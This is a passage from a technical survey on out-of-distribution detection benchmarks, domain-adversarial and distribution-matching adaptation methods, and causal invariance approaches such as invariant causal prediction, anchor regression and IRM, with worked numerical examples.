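These comparisons assume that the OOD images show no known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by looking through 400 random images from each of the commonly used OOD sets for ImageNet. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist.

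Some of these errors came from overlapping class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images accidentally included a known object. For example, a picture of a table knife also showed a plate, and a picture of a striped texture showed a zebra.

Contaminated images count against better classifiers. In one picture of a desert road, a vision transformer recognized a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its high confidence counted as a detection error. A ResNet-50 missed the pole, so its confidence was low and the benchmark counted the image as correctly flagged. Contamination also hid differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four datasets, FPR95 fell more for the Mahalanobis distance than for MSP in all four.

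SSB-hard is still one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Suppose an ideal detector flags every SSB-hard image without an ImageNet object and treats the other 41.6% like ordinary ID images. It accepts 95% of those, so its measured FPR95 is 39.5%, and its AUROC is 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79. Rozumnyi and colleagues report better scores for ViM on EVA02-L, a large transformer, with an FPR95 of 33.1% and an AUROC of 0.927. If the sample of 400 was representative, ViM must have improved its score by flagging at least a fifth of the images that do contain ImageNet objects.

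Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this problem. They chose 64 classes outside ImageNet, inspected every image themselves, and removed any that showed even part of an ImageNet object or that they were unsure about. Many of the eleven detectors they tested on it didn't consistently beat MSP.

Their rule that an image is ID if it contains one known object is debatable. In another of their examples, the transformer recognized some oranges behind a flying fox, but someone looking for unknown animals would want that picture flagged. Leaving such pictures out of the test set makes sense under either rule.

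Even a clean OOD set can differ from ImageNet in lighting or photographic style, and a detector may respond to those differences instead of the new objects. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tries to limit them by taking its pictures from ImageNet-21K and choosing the classes by hand. It has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). On these pictures, the improvements of many newer detectors disappeared. *ImageNet-OOD* concludes that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, which is a problem for anyone who wants to flag new kinds of objects but accept blurred pictures of familiar ones.

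### Mislabeled pictures from ImageNet itself

Rozumnyi and colleagues' Fi-ImageNet-1k benchmark takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. A recent reannotation of all 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. The team's annotators re-examined these, using evidence such as a language model's description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes. They decided that 962 showed an ImageNet class after all and that 980 were too ambiguous to use. The other 655 showed objects from 522 other classes. One was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labeled "electric ray".

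With EVA02-L, the best of 21 post-hoc detectors had an FPR95 of 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. DINOv3-7B, a much larger supervised model, did best of the eight models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, but its FPR95 was still 64.4%.

The lowest FPR95 in the study, about 51%, came from a different kind of method, which combined SigLIP2-g, a CLIP-style model, with negative labels written by a language model. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead used the correct names of the 522 outside classes as negative labels, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The model can evidently distinguish most of these objects from ImageNet's classes, but only with the correct names as labels.

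The 655 pictures are only 1.3% of the validation set, and the people who labeled ImageNet had mislabeled every one of them, so these error rates are far from typical. ImageNet's training labels probably contain similar mistakes, in which case the classifiers learned some of the same confusions from them. The test is still useful for measuring how well detectors handle close relatives of known classes that people also find hard to tell apart.

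### The same detector on different networks

Krumpl and colleagues tested their 56 ResNet-50 networks on eight OOD sets. Detection improved with accuracy only up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original training recipe. The rank correlation was 0.38 up to that level and −0.082 above it, so accuracy barely predicts detection among the more accurate networks. Most of the less accurate networks were trained adversarially, which makes a classifier resist small malicious changes to the pixels but can lower its accuracy. The initial rise may therefore partly reflect the effects of that method.

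Some training recipes that raise accuracy make detection much worse. MixUp trains on blends of two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportions, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and splits the label between them. Both raised accuracy, but average FPR95 rose from 42.1% with the original recipe to 52.9% with MixUp and 58.9% with CutMix.

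Krumpl and colleagues found that such heavy augmentation compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits. This is plausible, since a target of 0.7 discourages the network from making one logit much larger than the rest. Familiar inputs then lose some of the strong responses that distinguished them from unfamiliar ones. Scores that rely on the logits or on particular activation patterns degrade most, while those based on distances and other feature statistics are more stable.

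Augmentation doesn't always have this effect. AugMix combines several distorted versions of a picture and leaves its label unchanged. Training with it gave an average FPR95 of 40.8%, slightly better than the original recipe. Zhang and colleagues also found that AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, their best result on that test.

No detector was best on every network. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks.

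Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics of features from many layers, was among the most consistent detectors. In OpenOOD v1.5, however, its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.617, close to the bottom. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that follows the original method more closely, which may explain much of the discrepancy.

### Counting the classifier's own mistakes

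AUROC for OOD detection doesn't measure whether the classifier labels ID inputs correctly. Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with 0.677. For nearest neighbors, the AUROCs were 0.891 and 0.840. MSP therefore tends to confuse OOD inputs with misclassified ID inputs, which may be acceptable if a person should review both.

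Risk-coverage measures count a wrong label on an input from a known class as an error, and also any label on an input from a new class. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are errors. Suppose the system's answers to four inputs, in order of falling confidence, are right, wrong, right and wrong. As coverage rises from 25% to 100%, the risk is 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The average of these risks, called AURC, is 0.33, and lower is better. AUGRC divides the number of accepted errors by all four inputs at every step, which gives 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and an average of 0.25.

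*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used both measures to compare detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple probability scores were best at finding misclassified inputs. For detecting new classes on convolutional networks, margin-based scores did best on near-OOD inputs, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the inputs became less similar to the training data. On fine-tuned transformers, the best detectors of new classes mostly measured how much of an input the main feature directions fail to capture, as ViM's residual does.

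This dependence seems partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of detectors from eight measurements of a network's features and final-layer weights, without using OOD data. They trained it on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. With the best detector from each shortlist, the gap to the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller than with the strongest single detector. But a user would still have to work out which detector on the shortlist was best.

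### Recognizing the dataset instead of the novelty

Some detectors fit many weights to example OOD images. Researchers usually test these detectors on other images from the same OOD dataset, so a detector can't score well by memorizing individual images. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared this with a stricter test, for which they fitted the detector to all the benchmark's OOD datasets except the one they tested it on. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

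| What the researchers fit | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset withheld | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, on the designated validation set | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| 13 weights, on summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| One weight per feature | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

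When a detector fits one weight per feature, about three quarters of its apparent improvement on ImageNet disappears on a new test dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse on a new test dataset than a detector with no fitted parameters. Tuning a single constant on the designated validation set doesn't inflate the result, so the usual OpenOOD procedure is sound for detectors with only one constant to tune.

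The fitted detectors had learned to recognize particular OOD datasets. If many pictures in an OOD set resemble ImageNet's class "honeycomb", a detector that uses the distance to each class separately can learn to flag anything near "honeycomb". This works on more pictures from that set but not on pictures of plants. Lee and Kang tested this explanation by sorting the distances from smallest to largest, which hides the class each distance belongs to. With 13 weights on ImageNet, withholding the dataset reduced AUROC by 0.023 for sorted distances, compared with 0.115 for unsorted distances.

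For linear detectors, they also derived a formula for the loss:

loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the vector from the average ID input to the average input of the test OOD dataset, rescaled by the covariance of the data. θ is the angle between Δ and the average direction of the other OOD datasets. If every OOD dataset lay in the same direction, cos θ would be 1, and a detector fitted on some of them would work on all. The average cosine was 0.42 when the detector's inputs revealed class identity and 0.91 when they didn't. These cosines correspond to losses of about 58% and 9% of the separation. Across 11 ImageNet networks, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

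These results cast some doubt on older work. The 2018 Mahalanobis detector that combined several layers had separate weights for each OOD dataset, just as ODIN had separate constants. The effect on ODIN was probably small, since Lee and Kang found that tuning one constant on the test dataset inflated AUROC by only 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues' linear "oracle" is more susceptible to this inflation because it had a weight for every feature. Part of its lead over real detectors may have come from recognizing the OOD dataset. Domain generalization researchers already have a rule that results tuned on the test domain need a disclaimer.

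### Verdicts that change with the reference images

A detector's scores also depend on which ID images were available for computing its class averages. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by redrawing the reference images 200 times, with replacement, and recomputing a score that relies mainly on the distance to the nearest class average. For most inputs, the standard deviation of the score is roughly

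T ≈ σ/√n

Here n is the number of reference images in the nearest class, and σ is how much that class varies in the direction of the input. If σ is 2, T is 0.1 with 400 images and 0.4 with 25. If an input's score is 0.2 from the threshold, the chance that new reference images would move it to the other side is about 2% with 400 images and 31% with 25.

Detectors' decisions are therefore less reliable for rare classes. On a skin-lesion dataset with 80 to 4,693 images per class, the full version of the formula explained 92% of the variation in instability, but 28% when Lee and Kang replaced each class's image count with the average.

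An OOD score doesn't identify unstable verdicts. For nine of eleven common scores, inputs that scored as more unfamiliar tended to have more stable verdicts, because far-OOD inputs usually differ from a class in directions along which the class hardly varies, so σ is small. Removing the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis scores left verdicts that were about 3% less stable on ImageNet and 13% less stable on the skin lesions than removing inputs at random did.

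A detector should give a stable result for a clearly out-of-distribution image, so this isn't a defect in detection. But the OOD score doesn't measure how far to trust the detector. Lee and Kang resampled only one kind of score and compared the others with it, so the instability of a logit score such as energy might follow a different pattern.

### What a high score allows a user to expect

A high AUROC on clean test images is good evidence that the detector will rank similar images correctly on the same network, but error rates vary too much between test sets to expect a single one. Even with the best detector for each test set, EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 1.2% on iNaturalist's plants and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. An average over mostly far-OOD sets is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle close relatives of the known classes.

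Published detector rankings are most useful for networks with standard training. For a network trained with heavy augmentation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or running a new comparison on that network. If a detector has weights fitted to OOD examples, the relevant figure is its result on a dataset not used in the fitting.

A detector that scores well on OOD benchmarks may still miss the classifier's mistakes on known classes. Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that feature-based OOD detectors are consistently worse than MSP at catching these mistakes. When they combined MSP with a distance computed from feature directions outside the main ones, it matched or improved on MSP alone in 382 of 385 tests under covariate shift. A system that has to handle both new objects and errors on known classes should therefore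 have a separate test for each.

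## Training features to look alike across domains

A detector that flags every photograph from a new camera is of little use if the camera is permanent, because the classifier then has to label the new photographs correctly. One way to prepare it is to train its features to have the same distribution for photographs from both the old and new cameras. What the final layer learned from the old photographs may then also work on the new ones.

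Researchers call such features domain-invariant. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) uses the same term for features from which one predictor is correct in every domain, even if their distribution differs between domains. Causal methods mostly aim for this second kind of invariance.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

The theory behind feature matching involves a source domain S, where the learner has labelled data, and a target domain T, where it has only unlabelled inputs. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove that every two-class classifier h in a given family satisfies

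ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε_joint

Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, and ε_joint is the lowest sum of the two that any single classifier in the family achieves. A further term, omitted here, shrinks as the number of unlabelled samples grows. The distance between the domains is

d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

where the maximum is over all pairs of classifiers in the family. It is large if, for example, two classifiers agree on nearly all source inputs but disagree on many target inputs. The source data then can't show which of them is right about the target.

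The proof compares h with the best joint classifier. h can be wrong on the target only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. They disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Estimating the distance requires no class labels, only a second classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that classifier's error rate is e, the distance is roughly 2(1 − 2e). Suppose the source error is 5%, ε_joint is 2%, and the domain classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The target error is then at most 5% + 20% + 2% = 27%. If the domain classifier is wrong only 10% of the time, the bound rises to 87%, which is useless for a two-class problem.

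The bound suggests training features that keep the source error low and make the domains hard to tell apart. But nobody can measure ε_joint without target labels, and it can grow as training changes the features.

### Domain-adversarial training

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) turned this suggestion into a method called DANN. The network's feature extractor feeds a label head, which predicts the class, and a domain head, which predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. In the image experiments, each batch was half labeled source images and half unlabeled target images.

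The label head learns from the source images and the domain head from all of them, each by reducing its own loss in the usual way. The feature extractor updates its weights θ by

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ)

where μ is the step size and λ sets the strength of the matching. Because of the minus sign before λ, the extractor moves toward features that lower the label loss but raise the domain loss. Suppose that, for one weight, the label gradient is 0.2 and the domain gradient is −0.5. With λ = 1, adding the gradients would give −0.3, so training would increase the weight and make the domains easier to tell apart. Subtracting gives 0.7, so training decreases it.

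A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain head makes this easy to implement. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation. Ganin and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 during training because the domain head's early gradients are noisy. The finished classifier doesn't need the domain head.

The table gives their accuracies on target images.

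| Source | Target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on labelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | The same kind of digits blended into color photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-generated numbers | House numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs | Photographed traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

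The gains are large, but adaptation from handwritten digits to house numbers failed. When classifying product reviews as favorable or unfavorable, DANN beat an ordinary network by an average of only 0.2 percentage points over twelve pairs of product types.

Another result from the reviews fits the theory poorly, since it shows that features can transfer well without matching across domains. An older method that learns features by reconstructing damaged inputs generally improved accuracy on new product types, but it also made the domains easier to tell apart.

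### Matching covariances and averages

Other methods replace the domain head with a formula for the difference between two sets of features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the covariance matrices C_S and C_T of the source and target features:

L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4m²)

The numerator is the sum of the squared differences between entries, and m is the number of features. If two features with variance 1 are uncorrelated in the source but have a correlation of 0.5 in the target, two entries differ by 0.5. The numerator is then 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and the loss is 0.5/16, or about 0.03.

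This loss ignores the averages, so it is zero if the target features are the source features shifted by a constant. It is also zero if the network maps every image to the same point, which is why Sun and Saenko also train with the classification loss. Their method raised average target accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1% on pictures of 31 kinds of office objects from three collections. CORAL is easy to add to a network and is still used, for example in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026).

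The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any difference between two distributions. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors:

MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2 E k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are features of random source images, and t and t′ are features of random target images. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each domain but 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.4. It falls to zero when images are as similar across domains as within them. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, this happens only if the two distributions are identical. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) applies MMD to the last three layers of a network, where features are the most specific to the original dataset. In Sun and Saenko's comparison, this method averaged 71.3% on the office objects.

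### How matching can raise the error

Target error can be high even when the features match perfectly across domains and the classifier makes no mistakes on the source. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with inputs on a line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5, and target inputs between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain.

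If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so their features match perfectly. But label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any label predicted for a given feature value is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so the two errors always sum to 1, and a perfect source classifier gets every target input wrong. The distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound has fallen to zero, but ε_joint has risen from 0 to 1. *DIRL* (2020), which concerns transfer from simulation to the real world, calls this failure cross-label matching.

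Matching also causes errors when class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose cats make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and the features match perfectly. Any classifier that uses these features predicts "cat" at the same rate p in both domains. Its source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error at least |p − 0.9|, so the two sum to at least 0.4. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "cat" for half of the target images and misclassifies at least 40 of every 100. Features that didn't match might have allowed it to classify them all correctly.

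Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching between two-class domains:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_label − D_feature)²

D_label is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the domains' label distributions, and D_feature is the same distance between their feature distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when D_label is at least as large as D_feature. It holds because a classifier's predictions can't differ more between domains than the features do, so if the true labels differ more than the features, some predictions must be wrong.

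In the cat example, D_label is about 0.38, so the bound gives only about 0.07 for perfect matching, much weaker than the 0.4 from counting predictions directly. But the bound also shows that a classifier with no errors in either domain needs a feature distance of at least 0.38, and training the features to fool a domain head removes that distance.

Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on three sets of digit images with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. This agrees with the theory, though cross-label matching could also cause the decline.

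### Matching within each class

The obvious remedy is to match the features of cats with cats and dogs with dogs across domains, while letting the proportions of cats and dogs differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the features match within every class, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest error rate on any source class. If a classifier mislabels 2% of source cats and 5% of source dogs, the two errors sum to at most 10%. If 90% of the target images are cats, the target error would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%.

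Because the target images have no labels, a method called CDAN uses the classifier's predictions instead. It multiplies each prediction by the features and gives the result to the domain head. But if the classifier labels target dogs as cats, training may match them with source cats. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also extend the lower bound to CDAN and to any number of classes, so this change alone doesn't solve the problem of different class frequencies.

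They therefore reweight the source. Each class gets the weight w = P_T(y)/P_S(y), which is 1.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs in the example, and the method matches the target features to the weighted source features. The weights can be estimated without target labels from the classifier's error rates on the source and its predictions on the target. If it labels 90% of cats and 90% of dogs correctly, and 90% of the target images are cats, it should label 82% of the target images "cat" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Given an observed 82%, the same equation can be solved for the share of cats.

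This calculation assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on each class in both domains, as it would if the features already matched within classes. The method therefore needs reasonably good features from the start. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report that reweighted versions of DANN, CDAN and a third method outperformed the originals, by a very large margin when class frequencies differed greatly.

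Reweighting doesn't fix cross-label matching. In the example on a line, both labels are equally common in both domains, so the weights are all 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a guarantee for reweighted matching, but they rule out this case by assuming that each class occupies its own region of feature space, the same region in both domains. Checking this assumption requires some target labels, but even a small labelled sample would probably reveal that two classes had been swapped.

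### When the target is unknown

These methods are all forms of domain adaptation, since they need unlabelled target data. Domain generalization has no target data, but the learner can still match the training domains with each other. Because it has labels for all of them, it can match them within each class. However, it can't measure or reduce the distance to a domain it hasn't seen.

*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a different training objective, but its two-class model also shows why matching the training domains may not be enough. The model could describe pictures of birds where, in every domain, half of the birds are waterbirds and half of the backgrounds are water. Waterbirds appear on land, or landbirds on water, in 5% of training pictures and 95% of test pictures. A feature that records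 only the background has the same distribution in every domain, so it meets the matching requirement perfectly, but a classifier that relies on it goes from 5% error in training to 95% in testing. Matching within classes would penalize this feature if the rate of mismatched backgrounds varied between training domains, but not if it were 5% in all of them.

Theory guarantees little about unseen domains in general. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) bounds the average error on new domains drawn at random from the same population as the training domains. The bound contains the training error, measures of the model's complexity and sampling terms, but no distance between domains. One sampling term is 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n) for n training domains, where the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At δ = 0.05, this term is about 2.0 for four domains, which makes the bound uninformative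 because the error can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. The bound is therefore most useful as an argument for simpler models and for tuning them on held-out domains.

### Matching and pretrained features

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, studied why such methods had failed to beat ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. On handwritten digits whose color code changed from domain to domain, most methods produced features that were indistinguishable across the training domains but not the unseen ones, and their error on unseen domains was usually above 80%. One method penalizes statistical dependence between the features and the domain. When the penalty was strong enough, the features matched across all the domains and error on the unseen ones fell to 9%. Matching can therefore help a great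 deal when it extends to the new domain.

The results were different for Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals used for tumor detection. Matching extended to the unseen hospitals, but it didn't correlate with accuracy there. As the hospitals became harder to tell apart, tumor and healthy tissue from unseen hospitals often became harder to separate. This happened even with ordinary training, which has no matching term. This loss of information may also affect out-of-distribution detection, because a feature-based detector can't flag a change that is no longer reflected in the features.

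Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained without labels on ImageNet, froze its features and trained only a linear classifier on top. The features differed clearly between hospitals, yet the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. At the other unseen hospital, the error was 13.8%, compared with 16.4%. With the features frozen, two methods designed for domain generalization did no better than ordinary training.

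This comparison changes both the pretraining and the network architecture, so it doesn't isolate the effect of matching. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link is unclear. It does show that a classifier can work well at a new hospital even when its features reveal which hospital an image came from. Good pretrained features probably make matching less risky, because matching is less likely to swap classes that already form separate groups in both domains. But such features leave less for matching to improve, and forcing the domains together could still remove information that the classifier needs.

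## Causal invariance: from stable regressions to invariant risk minimization

Causal methods require only that the relationship between the features and the label stays the same across environments. The distribution of the features can differ, as it did between the hospitals Galstyan and colleagues studied.

### Causal models and stable mechanisms

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable V:

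V ← f(parents of V, noise)

The parents are the direct causes of V, and the noise terms of different variables are independent. The arrow marks a one-way assignment. Heating a room raises the reading on its thermometer, but raising the reading by holding a match to the thermometer doesn't heat the room.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. Heating the room replaces the equation for its temperature but leaves the thermometer's equation unchanged. The causal approach assumes that, in general, a variable's distribution given its direct causes stays fixed when other parts of the system change. If environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the label, the label depends on its direct causes in the same way in all of them, but its relationship with its effects may change.

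Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables:

X₁ ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y. With σ² = 10, a linear regression on both inputs gives

Ŷ = 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂

and its mean squared error is 0.91. X₂ gets most of the weight because it is a much closer copy of Y than X₁ is. A regression on X₁ alone gives Ŷ = X₁, with an error of 10.

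Now suppose the last equation changes to X₂ ← −Y + noise. The first predictor's error rises to about 70, while the error of the causal predictor, which uses X₁ alone, stays at 10. More extreme interventions on X₂ can increase the first predictor's error without limit. But under the original conditions, the causal predictor's error is eleven times the first predictor's, so using it makes sense only if changes of this kind are likely.

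Even when the equations are unknown, data from a second environment can give some evidence of which regression is stable. With σ² = 20, the regression on both inputs has weights of 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0.09 and 0.91, but the regression on X₁ alone still has a weight of 1.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such hints to find the direct causes of Y. Their method has three steps:

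1. Fit a regression of Y on every subset of the input variables, including the empty subset.
2. Test whether each regression is the same in all environments, and reject the subset if it isn't.
3. Return the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

One of their tests fits a single regression to all the data and computes the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y. It rejects the subset if the average or the variance of the residuals differs between environments.

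Suppose that the noise in Y always has variance 10, but the variance of X₁ is 10 in one environment and 40 in another. With unlimited data, separate regressions in the two environments would give these results:

| Subset | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Residual variances | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | None | 20 and 50 | Reject |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | Accept |
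| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 | Reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 | Accept |

The last subset passes because X₂ depends on Y in the same way in both environments. Only X₁ appears in both accepted subsets, so the method returns X₁. With little data, the test might also accept X₂ alone, since the regressions of Y on X₂ are nearly identical in the two environments. The accepted subsets would then have no variable in common, so the method would return the empty set.

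Because of this caution, the answer has at most a 5% chance of including a variable that isn't a direct cause, provided each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time. This guarantee needs no correction for the number of subsets tested, because the true set of causes is one of them, and if it passes, the intersection can't contain anything outside it. Users also don't have to know which variables changed between environments. But with only one environment, the empty subset always counts as stable, so the method can't identify any causes.

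In data from gene-knockout experiments, Peters and colleagues found that one gene's activity varied clearly more after interventions on other genes than without any intervention. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only the second gene passed the test.

The method has two drawbacks for machine learning. The number of subsets to test doubles with each extra variable, reaching about a million for 20 variables. The method also requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the noise variance changes from 10 to 20, so the method rejects even X₁.

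### Anchor regression

Protection against arbitrarily large interventions is often more than a user needs. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise between causal and ordinary regression. An anchor A is a variable that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary, such as the environment's label. For a linear predictor with weights b and residual r = Y − Xᵀb, anchor regression minimizes

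E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

P_A r is the part of the residual that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the environment's label, P_A r is the average residual in each environment. The first term then measures errors within environments, and the second measures how far off the predictions are on average in each one.

Suppose one predictor has average residuals of +2 and −2 in two equally common environments, with a variance of 3 within each. Its loss is 3 + 4γ. A second predictor has average residuals of +0.5 and −0.5 and a variance of 8 within each environment, so its loss is 8 + 0.25γ. At γ = 1, which is ordinary least squares, the first predictor has the lower loss (7 versus 8.25), but at γ = 5 the second does (9.25 versus 23).

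As γ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, which estimates the weights using only the variation that comes from the anchor. This gives the causal weights if, among other conditions, the anchor affects Y only through X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that intermediate values of γ minimize the worst-case error over shifts up to a size that increases with γ. This guarantee holds even if the anchor affects Y directly, although the weights then have no causal interpretation.

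Anchor regression protects only against shifts that resemble those the anchor produces in training. In the X₁–X₂ example, the environments differ in their variances but not their averages. With the environment's label as the anchor, the second term is zero for every linear predictor, so anchor regression gives the same answer as ordinary regression and is just as vulnerable to a reversal of X₂.

### Invariant risk minimization

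Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression both start from meaningful input variables. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant for inputs such as images, where a network has to learn the features. It splits the predictor into a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w, and solves

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimizes Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Without the condition on w, the problem is ordinary training (ERM) with each environment weighted equally. The condition requires that no other classifier using the same features has a lower loss in any training environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means the average label for a given feature value is the same in every training environment where that value occurs.

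In the X₁–X₂ example, features that keep both inputs fail the condition because the best weights differ between environments. Features that keep only X₁ meet it. Features that discard everything also meet it, but the loss rules them out because they predict badly. Requiring feature distributions to match across environments would reject X₁, because its variance differs between them.

Solving this problem directly is hard because checking each candidate Φ requires training a separate classifier for every environment. One shortcut is to penalize the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but Arjovsky and colleagues found that this penalty can jump abruptly. If Φ multiplies X₂ by a tiny number, the best classifier compensates by multiplying it by a huge one, so the penalty jumps when Φ's multiplier reaches zero.

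Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier instead. Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single multiplier set to 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the loss there has zero slope with respect to w. IRMv1 penalizes any slope:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The ordinary regression fitted to both environments together has weights of 0.06 and 0.94. With squared error, its slope is about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training doesn't correct them, but IRMv1 squares each one separately, so they no longer cancel. The only linear predictors with zero slope in both environments are X₁ and the constant 0. With a large enough λ, IRMv1 therefore comes close to the causal predictor.

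### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, an artificial task made from images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0–4 one label and digits 5–9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They colored each digit red or green according to its final label, but made the color disagree with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

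So a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach 75% accuracy in every environment, while one that uses only color averages 85% in training and gets 10% in the test. The "oracle" in the table is a network trained in the ordinary way on grayscale copies of the images, so it can't use color.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
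| Grayscale oracle | 73.5% | 73.0% |
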